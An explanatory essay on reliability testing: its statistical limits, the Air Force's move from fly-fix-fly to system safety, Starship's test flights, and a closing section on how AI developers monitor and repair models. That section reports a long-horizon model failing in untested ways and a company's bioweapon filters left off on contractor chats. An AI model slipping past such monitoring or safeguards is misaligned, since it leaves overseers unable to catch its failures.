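More recent assessments cover the testing system as well as the weapons. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (December 2025) reported that another GAO review found gaps between Pentagon test policies and leading practices. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judged a new Navy radar-jamming system unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because of lingering reliability problems. But FlightGlobal reports that DOT&E also found the jammer performed as well as the system it was replacing, and in some cases better.

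DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for combining tests by contractors, developers and military users, to field weapons faster and find faults while they are cheaper to correct. This could help, since contractors' tests reveal real faults too. But analysts would have to pool the results carefully, because a growth curve fitted to laboratory and field tests together may mostly reflect the change in test conditions.

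Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that a reorganization begun in May 2025 cut the office's authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs using a faster route for developing and fielding weapons. The defense secretary said in a memo that the cuts would save $300 million a year and make the armed forces more efficient. The office's staff warned that the services could use the faster routes to avoid tests required by law.

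### How many trials a rare fault takes

Even when tests match real use perfectly, n trials without a failure still leave a failure rate as high as about 3/n plausible. If a system has probability p of failing in each independent trial, its chance of surviving all n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For small p, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

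| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The third line matches the 299 flights needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing a 1-in-100 fault. Engineers who planned to accept one failure and show a failure rate below 1 percent would need 473. Few missile programs could afford either number.

Fixing a fault makes reliability harder to estimate. If a missile program's 200th test flight fails and engineers redesign a valve, all 200 flights tested the old design. A strict statistician would start counting again from zero. Growth models let engineers keep using the earlier results, but only by assuming that reliability follows the chosen curve.

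Short tests can also reject good systems. STAT COE (2013), a report from a Pentagon center for test statistics, criticizes a popular rule that a system must run for three times its required MTBF with no more than one failure. Passing gives 80 percent confidence that the system meets the requirement, but a system twice as good as required would fail 44 percent of the time.

The required test time becomes impractical for the most dangerous failures. Designers of critical airliner systems often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence, they would need 3 billion test hours without a failure. A thousand copies running continuously would take about 340 years.

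Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993. They also rejected an apparent way around it, writing several versions of a program and relying on them not to fail together. Engineers could test each version to a much lower standard and multiply their failure probabilities, but only if the versions failed independently, and proving that would take about as much testing as the method was meant to avoid. Boeing's analysts had faced a similar problem with Minuteman's safeguards, where one fire could defeat two circuits at once.

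Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a related argument the same year. Suppose engineers know nothing about a program's failure rate beforehand, so they treat all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance that the program runs for another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another 10,000 without one.

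Engineers usually know more than the formula assumes. They may have used simple, familiar parts or proved mathematically that a piece of code meets its specification. That evidence can justify more confidence, but most of it comes from analysis, so the argument against relying on testing alone still holds. Engineers can also speed up some tests by shaking equipment harder or heating it more than normal use would. This exposes weak joints and worn bearings sooner, but it does little to reveal faults triggered only by a rare sequence of commands.

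### Hazards that never reach the curve

Engineers build a growth curve from the failures that occur during testing, so a hazard that never causes a failure in testing has no effect on the curve. For example, the silo elevator could crush a missile against a closed door, but no number of tests with the door open would have added that hazard to the curve.

The rule of 3/n has the same limitation, because it holds only if the trials are a fair sample of how people will use the system, including their mistakes. The National Academies panel points out that software always responds identically under the same conditions, so its failures seem random only because the conditions vary. Repeating a successful test a thousand times therefore reveals almost nothing about a command that the testers never tried.

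New conditions can also come from outside the system. The panel describes cases in which developers change one system and cause failures in another that exchanges data with it. The second system then appears to become less reliable although nobody has changed it, and its earlier growth curve could not have predicted the decline.

A simple failure count also gives every failure the same weight. Engineers could triple a launch system's MTBF by fixing blown fuses and faulty indicator lights while leaving the one fault that could destroy the silo. They can reduce this problem by recording dangerous failures separately, but such failures should be rare, and a growth curve fitted to one or two points is of little use.

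The loss of a Milstar military satellite in 1999 shows how a launch record can mislead. Leveson reports that the Titan IV rocket program had cut back system safety and engineering work during operations, partly because managers thought it was no longer needed. The program's risk analysis considered only problems from earlier launches, so it rated the preparation of numerical constants for the flight software as low risk. An error in that work contributed to putting the satellite into a useless orbit. Leveson proposed examining every step critical to the mission, which would have included checking those constants regardless of how many earlier launches had succeeded.

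## What a lost test vehicle costs, from Atlas to Starship

Every test flight of a ballistic missile uses up the missile, whether or not the flight succeeds, so a failure requires an extra missile only if engineers have to repeat the test. Of the first 24 Titan I flights, 15 met their objectives. At a 90 percent success rate, the Air Force would have needed about 17 missiles for the same 15 successes, or about seven fewer.

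One explanation for the end of fly-fix-fly is that missiles became too expensive to test that way. This would be convincing if each missile was very expensive and the Air Force was short of money when it changed its methods.

### The price of a missile

Even congressional auditors had trouble finding out what the missiles cost. GAO chose Thor for its first review of the Air Force's missile programs, and *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* states that the auditors could not access basic information, records and reports.

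*ICBM Force Objectives*, a planning document from February 1958, gives expected spending and the number of missiles planned for fiscal 1964. The last column adjusts the averages for inflation using the US consumer price index (CPI-U), assuming the plan's figures are in 1958 dollars.

| Missile | Planned spending, fiscal 1958–64 | Missiles planned for 1964 | Average per missile | In 2024 dollars |
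|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | $2.67 billion | 90 | $29.7 million | about $320 million |
| Titan | $3.24 billion | 110 | $29.5 million | about $320 million |
| Minuteman | $1.56 billion | 400 | $3.9 million | about $42 million |

These averages spread a whole program's budget over its missiles, so a single Atlas probably cost far less than $29.7 million. They also leave out Air Force spending on Atlas before fiscal 1958. An enthusiast site's history, *SM-65 Atlas Inter-Continental Ballistic Missile System 1956-1965*, puts the program's total cost at more than $4.3 billion in 1960 dollars, or about $46 billion in 2024 dollars by the same index. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas*, historians consider the program the most expensive engineering project up to that time.

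Titan I made 47 test flights from Cape Canaveral, and the plan called for 110 Titans in service. On those numbers, testing used about 30 percent of the missiles, though its share of the money could have been quite different.

### Comparing flights with analysis

Test flights were too expensive a way to find rare faults at almost any plausible price per flight. Suppose a flight cost $5 million in 1958 dollars and a fault made 1 flight in 100 fail. It would take 299 flights to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that failure at least once. Those flights would cost about $1.5 billion, more than half of the Atlas budget in the 1958 plan.

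If 100 engineers spent four years analyzing the design, at $25,000 per engineer per year, the analysis would cost $10 million. The table shows how many flights would be as likely as the analysis to find the fault.

| Chance that the analysis finds the fault | Equivalent flights | Cost of those flights |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | $10 million |
| 5% | 5 | $25 million |
| 50% | 69 | $345 million |
| 80% | 161 | $805 million |
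| 95% | 299 | $1.5 billion |

The analysis breaks even if it has only a 2 percent chance of finding the fault, no matter how many flights came before it. After 47 flights in which the fault never appeared, an analysis with a 50 percent chance of finding it is still worth 69 more flights.

This comparison is a little unfair to flight testing, because each flight tests the whole missile and the Air Force would have flown some missiles anyway. Analysts also raise false alarms, which may lead designers to spend money changing parts that would have worked.

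It also assumes that the fault is worth finding. A fault that stops 1 missile in 100 would disable about one of the 90 Atlases in the plan. The Air Force could compensate by buying one more missile for $5 million or less, which is cheaper than the analysis and far cheaper than the flights. On cost alone, an ordinary fault that rare is not worth fixing. The analysis is worth its price when a single failure costs much more than a missile, as it did each time an Atlas F blew up in its silo.

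### Whether the Air Force was short of money

In the mid-1950s, the missiles' top national priority secured their funding before anyone had to show that they would work or were worth the cost, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964). In 1955 a committee led by Hyde Gillette, an Air Force budget official, designed procedures that protected the missile budget from other programs. Procurement officers could issue preliminary contracts for any amount. Congress would approve a lump sum for new bases and review the details after the Air Force reported how it had used the money.

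Missile programs faced budget cuts in 1957. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an austerity program slowed Titan's production, and that critics said Titan doubled the basic cost of the missile effort by duplicating Atlas. Even so, the February 1958 plan gave Titan more money than Atlas.

Officials paid more attention to cost in the early 1960s. Hallion's foreword to Johnson's book describes a shift toward cost control as the Cold War eased, and says McNamara took over Schriever's procedures to strengthen his own control. The missile budget was still large. *Missile Hearings* (1961) puts the fiscal 1962 program under the Air Force's missile appropriation at $2.792 billion.

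The Air Force wrote its first system safety requirements in 1962, and the timing gives the cost explanation some support. But the effect of tighter budgets is easier to see elsewhere, such as in the boards that rejected any design change without a cost estimate. The Fletcher Committee objected to fly-fix-fly because of its danger rather than its cost, and the committee's extra switches made Minuteman more expensive.

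### All-up testing

Cost and schedule more clearly affected how the Air Force flight-tested its missiles. In all-up testing, every stage is live from the first launch, so engineers find upper-stage problems sooner than they did with Titan and use fewer vehicles.

Minuteman was the first American missile to begin this way. After the "spiraling cost" of earlier efforts, the Air Force wanted an ICBM it could build, operate and maintain at a reasonable cost (*Minuteman Turns 40*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001). On February 1, 1961, the first test missile left Cape Canaveral with all three stages and all its systems working, and flew 4,600 miles to its target area. The first squadron became operational two years later.

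The flight also helped Minuteman politically. Some people had seen the project as marginal, but after the flight succeeded, General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force Chief of Staff, approved plans to start retiring Atlas. A spectacular failure might have hurt the program as much as the success helped it.

In 1963 George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, decided to test the Saturn V moon rocket the same way. By 1964 Brigadier General Samuel Phillips, who had managed Minuteman for the Air Force, was deputy director of the Apollo program.

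All-up testing is a gamble that the lower stages will work. Suppose a program can afford six flights of a three-stage rocket. A step-by-step plan uses two flights with only the first stage live, two with the first and second stages live, and two with all three. The table assumes that the first and second stages each work either 90 or 60 percent of the time, and that engineers make no improvements between flights.

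| Average result of six flights | Lower stages 90% reliable | Lower stages 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| All-up: third stage gets its chance to fire | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| All-up: live third stage lost before firing | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Step by step: third stage gets its chance to fire | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Step by step: live third stage lost before firing | 0.4 | 1.3 |

All-up testing gives the third stage three times as many chances to fire, whether or not the lower stages are reliable. But with unreliable lower stages, nearly four of the six third stages are lost before they fire, and a step-by-step program would have used cheap dummy stages on most of those flights.

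Engineers therefore had to use ground tests to make each stage reliable before the first launch, a step the N1 program skipped for its complete first stage. Minuteman's solid-propellant motors could each be fired only once, so engineers could not test-fire the motor that would fly and had to judge it by firing others like it. Some events, such as high-speed stage separation, are very hard to reproduce on the ground and still had to be tested in flight.

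A good first flight also gave little evidence of how Minuteman would perform in military service. In October 1963 a crew from an operational base made the Strategic Air Command's first test launch, and the reentry vehicle overshot its target. The Air Force launched ICBMs only from its two coastal test sites until March 1965, when an unarmed Minuteman flew from a silo near Newell, South Dakota.

### Starship

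SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has returned to an approach much closer to fly-fix-fly with Starship, a very large two-stage rocket meant to be fully reusable. It flies prototypes early and accepts that some will explode. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its 2026 stock offering, excludes Starship test flights from the company's mission success rate. The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion* reports that test failures have led to hundreds of design changes. In the same article, Hans Koenigsmann, a former SpaceX executive, points out that each change to the rocket now requires a change to the factory, a problem similar to one Schriever's contractors faced.

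SpaceX flew Starship 15 times between 2023 and November 2026. It lost the upper stage on three flights in a row in early 2025, according to Moneywise. Flight 14, on September 28, 2026, was the first to reach orbit and released 26 satellites, but SpaceX cut the mission short because an engine had shut down early, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026).

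On November 13, Flight 15 put another 26 satellites into orbit. When the upper stage returned about 22 hours later, mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it for the first time. The arms had caught boosters on three earlier flights, but this flight's booster did not return.

Early accounts of the booster's loss differ. Infostart's *Történelmet írt a SpaceX, épségben visszatért a Starship* (2026) blames a fault in guidance, navigation and control. Naked Science's *Первая попытка полного спасения ракеты в истории наполовину не удалась* (2026) says SpaceX deliberately blew up the tanks after a simulated landing over the Gulf of Mexico. Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026), citing SpaceX, says the return burn ended early for lack of propellant and the booster's destruct system fired. SpaceX was still looking for the cause.

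Starship's flight record is short for such a complicated vehicle. Only the last four flights used Version 3, which one of its engineers calls "basically a clean-sheet design". A fault that occurs on 1 in 100 flights has about a 4 percent chance of appearing in four flights. One successful catch of the upper stage rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

SpaceX also flies Starship much less often than the early missile programs flew their missiles. Xataka's *Una red de control aéreo, un aviso a navegantes* gives 37 days as the shortest gap between two Starship flights, while in 1961 Yangel's team launched an R-16 every 13 days on average. The company tests on the ground as well, normally firing a new Starship's engines before launch.

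### What Starship costs

The best cost figures come from SpaceX's stock filings. The company had spent more than $15 billion on Starship by the time it filed, compared with roughly $400 million to develop its Falcon 9 rocket, according to Telegraph India's *SpaceX invests over $15 billion in Starship in push for airline-like rocketry*. It spent $1.8 billion on Starship research and development in 2024, $3 billion in 2025, and $930 million in the first three months of 2026.

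SpaceX flew five Starships in 2025 and spent an average of $600 million on research and development per flight. This is a poor estimate of the cost of one vehicle because it includes spending on design work, ground tests and vehicles that have not flown. Even at an assumed $100 million per vehicle, losing a Starship on each of 299 flights would cost about $30 billion, twice what SpaceX had spent on the whole program.

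Starship is therefore a cheap test vehicle only relative to SpaceX's income. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's satellite internet division made $4.4 billion in operating income in 2025, more than the Starship program spent. Teslarati's *SpaceX delivers blockbuster Q3 results as Super Intelligence segment booms* (2026) reports that SpaceX had about $90 billion in cash and marketable securities by the end of September 2026.

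Starship also has two advantages over a ballistic missile. It can do useful work on a test flight, as when it delivered satellites on Flights 14 and 15, and engineers can inspect a vehicle that comes back. On Flight 15, part of the heat shield had tiles with rounded edges, intended to reduce peak temperatures, which engineers can now compare with the ordinary tiles.

Reuse makes each failure more expensive, though. A Titan launch used up the missile whether or not it hit its target, but a failure can now destroy a booster that SpaceX expected to catch and fly again.

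### Costs to people outside the program

Test flights can endanger people outside SpaceX. Naked Science explains that a returning upper stage passes over populated parts of Mexico and the United States, where a crash would be unacceptable. SpaceX therefore checks the ship's systems in orbit before bringing it back, and can put it down in the ocean instead. A booster left floating in the sea can endanger ships.

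Aircraft and ships also have to keep clear of launches and reentries. Xataka reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American commercial launches, restricted flights near SpaceX's Texas launch and test sites from December 4, 2026, to January 1, 2027. The Coast Guard warned mariners about a possible rocket reentry in the Pacific on December 16. Air traffic agencies across Latin America and the Caribbean exchange launch information with the FAA so that they can reroute aircraft.

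The FAA can delay the next flight after a failure. In July 2026 it had to close its investigation of the previous Starship mishap before SpaceX could fly again, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026). Aviation Week's *FAA Clears SpaceX For Starship 14 Flight* (2026) reports that the agency issued a license for the first orbital flight in September. In January 2026 the FAA completed an environmental review covering up to 44 Starship launches a year from Florida, but said the review did not guarantee a launch license.

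Wall (2026) reports in *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year* that SpaceX has asked the FAA to raise its Texas launch limit from 25 a year to 456. Each launch uses the equivalent of 244 tanker trucks of natural gas, so 456 launches a year would need about 300 truckloads a day.

### When trial and error is affordable

That increase would let SpaceX learn much more from flying. At 25 launches a year, 299 flights would take about 12 years, but at 456 they would take less than eight months. If most of those flights carried paying cargo and returned safely, the company would collect the evidence in the course of its business, much as the Air Force learned about its aircraft from routine flying. SpaceX would also lose four or five Starships a year to a fault that destroyed the vehicle on 1 flight in 100, which would make the fault well worth fixing.

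Atlas and Titan could not work this way, because each test used up a missile and earned nothing, and once the Air Force had enough missiles it had little reason to keep flying them. Finding rare faults by trial and error was therefore too expensive, but the Air Force could afford to find common ones by flying, and did so for years. If the worst result of a fault was one lost missile, it could also buy a spare.

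A spare vehicle doesn't make up for a failure that kills people or launches a nuclear weapon. NASA has paid SpaceX at least $3 billion toward a version of Starship that is due to land astronauts near the Moon's south pole in 2028. SpaceX can replace prototypes of that lander if they are lost, but it needs another way to find the remaining faults before a crew is aboard.

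## How system safety's founders told the story, checked against the record

The engineers who founded system safety attribute the Air Force's change of method mainly to its accidents. In their account, aircraft crashes prompted the first calls to design safety in, and explosions in missile silos then exposed problems between subsystems that nobody had been assigned to look for. The Air Force retired Atlas early, and the Defense Department gave up fly-fix-fly and made contractors look for hazards in advance.

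Much of this holds up, but some of the causes and dates conflict with documents from the time.

### Where the account comes from

Leveson gives the fullest recent version, and she has written books on system safety since *Safeware* in 1995. She cites these works for the main parts of the story:

| Part of the account | Source |
|---|---|
| Air Force aircraft losses, 1952–66 | Hammer (1980) |
| Engineers' argument for designing safety in | Stieglitz (1948), Miller (1985) |
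| Concurrency and its costs | Rogers (1971) |
| Causes of Atlas launch failures | Air Force Space Division (1987) |
| Retirement of Atlas F for safety reasons | Rogers (1971) |

Only Stieglitz's article comes from the period it describes. Rogers published his textbook, *Introduction to System Safety Engineering*, six years after Atlas left service.

A few papers are earlier. In 1964 Gordon wrote that "costly missile mishap experience" had made clear the need for a comprehensive approach to safety, though he doesn't name the mishaps in his summary. Ruff and Haviland followed in 1965.

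Several of these writers helped build the field. According to a history in the Journal of System Safety (2014), C. O. Miller was technical lead of an aviation safety school at the University of Southern California. The school's course, under an Air Force contract, trained people for safety jobs on aerospace projects. On December 4, 1963, about 40 people came to hear Miller describe it, and a colleague invited them to join a new Aerospace System Safety Society for $2. Gordon, who wrote the history, was one of the ten charter members and later became the society's historian.

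System safety's founders had a professional interest in presenting their work as the answer to a disaster. They also knew things outsiders could not, because the missile programs were secret and only a small group of engineers and companies worked on them.

Later texts often repeat earlier ones without adding evidence. The Air Force Safety Agency and Gordon's history both call Stieglitz's views farsighted and quote the same sentences from his paper. The agency also acknowledges a 1987 Space Division handbook, apparently the one Leveson cites on Atlas launch failures. These accounts may therefore agree because they share a source.

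The agency dates the first missile safety specification, BSD Exhibit 62-41, to April 1960 on one page and April 1962 on the next. The later date is more likely, because the office that supposedly produced the specification didn't open until three months after the earlier one, and the "62" in the exhibit's number fits 1962.

### Whether the Atlas F explosions came first

In her article for *ASK Magazine*, a caption under a missile photograph calls the Atlas F silo explosions "one of the signals" that the Air Force needed system safety engineering. Leveson gives no dates for them there. Set beside the safety requirements, they come late:

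| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1960 | The Air Force opens a system safety office at its Ballistic Missile Division |
| December 1960 | A Titan I explodes in the Vandenberg test silo |
| July 1961 | The Air Force sets terms for the Fletcher Committee's study of Minuteman |
| April 1962 | BSD Exhibit 62-41 requires safety engineering for ballistic missiles |
| June 1963 | First Atlas F silo explosion |
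| September 1963 | MIL-S-38130 extends the requirement to other Air Force systems |
| February–May 1964 | Three more Atlas F silo explosions |
| June 1966 | The Defense Department adopts the specification |
| July 1969 | MIL-STD-882 |

The Atlas F explosions therefore can't have caused the 1962 requirement. Leveson's own dating supports this, since she wrote in 2020 that system safety was adopted 60 to 70 years earlier, which means 1960 at the latest.

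Her best defense is that other missiles had exploded by then. An Atlas blew up at Vandenberg in March 1960, four months before the safety office opened, and the Titan I silo was lost 16 months before the exhibit appeared. "Costly missile mishap experience" fits those years well. The later explosions illustrate the problem vividly, even though they happened too late to start the reform.

They could still have encouraged the Defense Department to extend the requirement to all the services in 1966 and 1969. But the Air Force Safety Agency says the 1969 standard came from a review that the three services began in August 1967 to clarify the old specification and give industry more guidance. Leveson herself says the Army adopted system safety because it was losing so many people in helicopter accidents.

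### Why Atlas went out of service

Drawing on Rogers, Leveson writes that investigations after the explosions revealed faults too expensive to correct, so the Air Force retired the whole system and sped up Minuteman. She says Atlas F was in service for less than two years, instead of the planned minimum of ten, "primarily because of safety deficiencies".

The stated length of service is about right for Atlas F, though perhaps a little short. The fleet had been operational for less than a year when the first silo exploded in June 1963, and the Air Force had retired it by March 1965, so it served between 21 and 33 months. Atlas as a whole served five and a half years.

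The ten-year plan is harder to reconcile with other documents. In February 1958, before any Atlas was in service, *ICBM Force Objectives* called Atlas and Titan "expensive and complex" and forecast that Minuteman would begin replacing them in 1963. It already earmarked surplus boosters for space programs.

But the Air Force did not expect Atlas to be replaced so quickly. The September 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* included plans for 126 Atlas missiles in 1966 and 117 in 1967. Something shortened Atlas's service life between that plan and the end of 1964.

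In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, General Earle Wheeler told McNamara in late November 1964 that he supported retiring Atlas and Titan I by the following summer because Minuteman silos could better withstand an attack and Minuteman took less time to launch. He also doubted that Atlas F could demonstrate adequate reliability in the time it had left. Retiring the two older missiles would save $515 million, which could pay for much of another 200 Minutemen. He did not mention explosions or safety.

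McNamara sent President Johnson his recommendations on December 3, 1964, in *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*. The copy at the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, compares the costs of the approved forces, the forces the services wanted, and the forces McNamara proposed, and lists six major issues for the coming years. As Wheeler's comments on the draft describe them, these issues range from a new bomber to fallout shelters and do not include missile accidents.

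The choice of which missiles to retire also fits poorly with the safety explanation. Titan I was retired at the same time as Atlas, although the launch exercises had not destroyed any of its operational silos. And in April 1964, after three of the four Atlas F explosions, military planners were calculating the savings from retiring Atlas D, Atlas E and Titan I that year, but they still had plans for Atlas F.

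The founders could reasonably reply that a budget memo describes a safety problem as a cost because someone would have to pay to correct it, and some of the $515 million may have been for corrections. Safety and reliability were also hard to separate in these silos. The missile that exploded at Walker site 2 had failed all seven of its earlier exercises, which a commander could count as a safety problem or a reliability problem.

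The explosions probably made it easier to retire Atlas F early, but they were not the main reason. Wheeler could make a complete case for retirement without them, and the Air Force had expected since 1958 that Minuteman would replace Atlas.

### Who was responsible for safety before 1962

People were considering the safety of whole missiles before the 1962 exhibit, though popular versions of the story sometimes imply otherwise. Besides the system safety office of July 1960, the Air Force held joint safety conferences with missile contractors. The second had taken place by July 1960, according to an article, reprinted in Veneer Magazine, about shipping the Bomarc air defense missile. The Air Force and industry also planned joint boards to review accidents.

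Engineers had begun analyzing the safety of a whole vehicle earlier, on Dyna-Soar, a crewed space glider that the Air Force never flew. The Air Force Safety Agency says their 1958 work was the first quantitative system safety analysis, and that the glider needed it because it posed unusual problems of emergency, rescue and survival. If so, concern for a crew led to the first such analysis, two years before the missile division had a safety office.

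Leveson's own claim, that nobody on the first missile projects was specifically responsible for system safety, is narrower and much easier to defend. An office that opened in July 1960 could not have influenced the basic design of Atlas, which had been in service since 1959. Joint accident boards would have met only after an accident. The systems engineers at Ramo-Wooldridge came closest to having that responsibility, but the Air Force had hired them to make the subsystems work together on schedule.

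### Whether anyone gave up fly-fix-fly

The Air Force Safety Agency says that "identify-analyze-control" has replaced fly-fix-fly, but its own figures show how much fixing continued. The Navy's F-14 fighter had a system safety program from the start, yet the services spent at least $110 million on 66 safety changes to it between 1973 and 1982. The Air Force's F-15 needed 35 safety modifications, which cost about $40 million in engineering change proposals alone.

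Some of those changes may have come from analysis rather than accidents, but all of them corrected a finished design.

Missile designers also kept learning from failed parts after the 1962 requirement. In its 1963 briefs, the Directorate of Aerospace Safety reported that many missile seals had failed because workers cut the rubber rings while rolling them over sharp corners. It told designers to round the corners. Fly-fix-fly works best in cases like this, where the failure is visible, the cause is known, and any later missile can use the same cheap repair.

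System safety depends partly on knowledge from old accidents. One of the field's founding principles, as the agency lists them, is that engineers should use earlier design faults to prevent new ones. Contractors also had to consider safety records from similar systems. For example, an analyst who knows that a Titan fell down its silo will ask about elevator brakes on the next missile.

Leveson calls it "gross irresponsibility" to neglect accident investigation in aviation, and equally irresponsible to base aviation safety on it. On that reading, the Defense Department gave up fly-fix-fly as its main defense against catastrophic hazards and kept it for everything else. Supporters exaggerate when they say simply that fly-fix-fly ended.

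### Other explanations for the change

Historians of the missile programs often say little about system safety. No chapter or section heading in Johnson's history contains the word "safety". His subject is systems management, the planning and control methods that the Air Force developed for missiles and computers. Johnson, who was an aerospace engineer before he became a historian, writes that configuration control had an "unexpected importance". In his account, failed flights and overspending led managers to control designs more tightly.

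Control over decisions also moved upward. An acquisition history published by the OSD Historical Office, which serves the Secretary of Defense, devotes a chapter to McNamara's contest with the services and dates this shift to 1961–64. The Air Force wrote its first safety specifications in the same years.

Management control explains the form of those specifications well. The 1962 exhibit called for a safety plan, and the Air Force had to approve the contractor's managerial and technical procedures. That fall, Minuteman's program director made system safety an item the contractor had to deliver, like a drawing or a test report. But a manager who wants control can demand plans for anything, so this doesn't explain why the specifications dealt with hazards.

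The reliability movement had already made prevention respectable. By February 1960 the services and their contractors were holding their *6th Joint Military-Industry Guided Missile Reliability Symposium*, where a speaker said it was usually more practical to fund reliability properly at the start than to pay for later modifications that brought limited improvement. He borrowed a phrase from a 1955 paper on allocating money for missile reliability programs. Safety engineers could use the same argument and several of the same methods, but reliability engineers had no reason to worry about a part that worked perfectly at the wrong moment.

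Fear of an accidental nuclear launch does explain the interest in such parts, and the dates fit. A list of documents from the Fletcher Committee (2016) shows how quickly people acted in the summer of 1961:

- July 26: the Air Force set the committee's terms of reference.
- August 14: the associate director of the Minuteman program sent Boeing a technical directive on protection against unauthorized launch.
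- August 16: General LeMay sent a personal message to the head of the Strategic Air Command.
- August 21: Colonel Phillips, who managed Minuteman, received a list of actions required after a committee meeting a few days before.
- August 31: Space Technology Laboratories had a preliminary study of ways to protect against inadvertent launch.

No missile had launched itself, so there was no accident to investigate. All this happened at least seven months before the 1962 exhibit.

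Minuteman used solid propellant, which removed the hazard behind the Atlas F explosions without any new safety method. The Air Force chose solid propellant because it expected the missile to be simpler and cheaper. Minuteman's safety record is therefore poor evidence for system safety, because the Air Force adopted the new propellant and the new method on the same missile.

Of these explanations, the danger of an accidental launch best accounts for why the Air Force turned to analysis when it did. Leveson includes it too, since she says the department found fly-fix-fly too costly and, for nuclear weapons, unacceptable. The silo explosions have received more attention, perhaps because they happened and could be photographed, while no accidental launch occurred.

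### Evidence that system safety reduced losses

Air Force accident rates fell a great deal after the service adopted system safety, but they were already falling. They fell by an average of about 12 percent a year from 1947 to 1959, and roughly 5 percent a year from then to the late 1980s.

The slower decline doesn't show that system safety failed. The easiest improvements usually come first, and the Air Force may have counted accidents differently in the two periods. Engines, training and maintenance also improved throughout, so the overall rate doesn't show how much system safety contributed.

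No study appears to have compared otherwise similar programs with and without system safety. The closest is a comparison of the Navy's F-4 and F-14, which even the Air Force Safety Agency does not treat as proof.

The Navy's gradual adoption of system safety offered a better opportunity to test it, because a researcher could have tracked aircraft of similar age and mission as each group adopted the method. Even then, managers might have chosen the most dangerous projects first, which would have made the method look less effective than it was.

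The safety record of nuclear weapons is the most important one, but it is also the least informative. Leveson points out that nuclear command systems have had some false alarms in 50 years but no losses. If each year is an independent trial with the same risk, 50 years without a loss rule out only annual risks above about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A system with a 2 percent chance of disaster each year would have a 36 percent chance of going 50 years without one.

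Some doubts also came from inside the field. Banas, a professional engineer in system safety, devoted his 1977 thesis to the possibility that the discipline, as practiced by the Defense Department and particularly the Navy's air command, kept people from using its methods. If he was right, a comparison of programs could find little benefit even if the methods worked well when engineers used them.

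The best evidence for those methods comes from individual hazards that engineers found before anyone was hurt. The Air Force Safety Agency gives several cases:

- On the F-18 fighter, designers wanted to allow hotter air in the ducts that carry it from the engines. A safety engineer persuaded the program that this was dangerous. He also pointed out that the shutoff valve had to close if it lost power.
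- On the B-52 bomber, an engineer studied the lugs that held a cruise missile to the wing. If the front ones retracted and the rear ones did not, the missile would tear away part of its mounting and could strike the wing and tail.
- On the Pave Low helicopter, an engineer discovered that a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot.

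The Pave Low engineer knew that two types of jet used the same radar system, so he told their programs about the fault. The services quickly banned all three aircraft from certain low-level missions until they corrected it. If a helicopter had flown straight into the ground, a crash investigator might well have recorded pilot error.

Supporters selected these cases, and nobody knows how many hazards the same engineers missed. An ordinary design review might have caught one or two of the faults they found. But the aircraft did have these faults, and everyone else had already missed at least the radar fault.

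The founders can also argue that system safety was too cheap to need much proof. The contractor's part of the F-14 safety program cost about $5 million over ten years, while safety changes to the finished aircraft cost $110 million. Avoiding 5 percent of those changes would have covered the contractor's cost. The agency estimates that the program cost less than a third of the price of one aircraft, so preventing a single crash in thirty years would have paid for it.

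## How frontier AI developers find and fix failures, 2022 to 2026

The companies that build frontier AI find many of their models' faults by running them. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets its abilities from training on huge amounts of text and from trial and error, so engineers can't tell from a design how it will behave. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it already called its approach "iterative deployment", which means putting a model into use, seeing what goes wrong and improving it.

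### From training to release

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, work through roughly the same steps:

1. Training. After learning from text, the model practices tasks in reinforcement learning (RL). Software scores its attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely.
2. Evaluation. Staff and outside testers measure what the model can do and how it behaves. To measure dangerous abilities, they often switch off safeguards that customers' versions have.
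3. Release in stages. Employees usually use the model before the public does.
4. Monitoring. Software, often another AI model, checks the model's activity for signs of trouble.
5. Repair. Developers restrict what the model can reach, block certain requests, or train it again.

A new restriction takes effect immediately but doesn't change the model's tendencies. Retraining can change them, but it takes longer and may unintentionally change other behavior.

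OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes one cycle of finding and fixing failures. Employees had been trying out a model that could work for long periods on a single task, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and began monitoring tasks from start to finish. It then restored limited access. The company wrote that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment" and that the model behaved more safely in actual use once it did better on the new tests.

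Monitoring helps only where developers have turned it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon on those chats.

### The attack on Hugging Face

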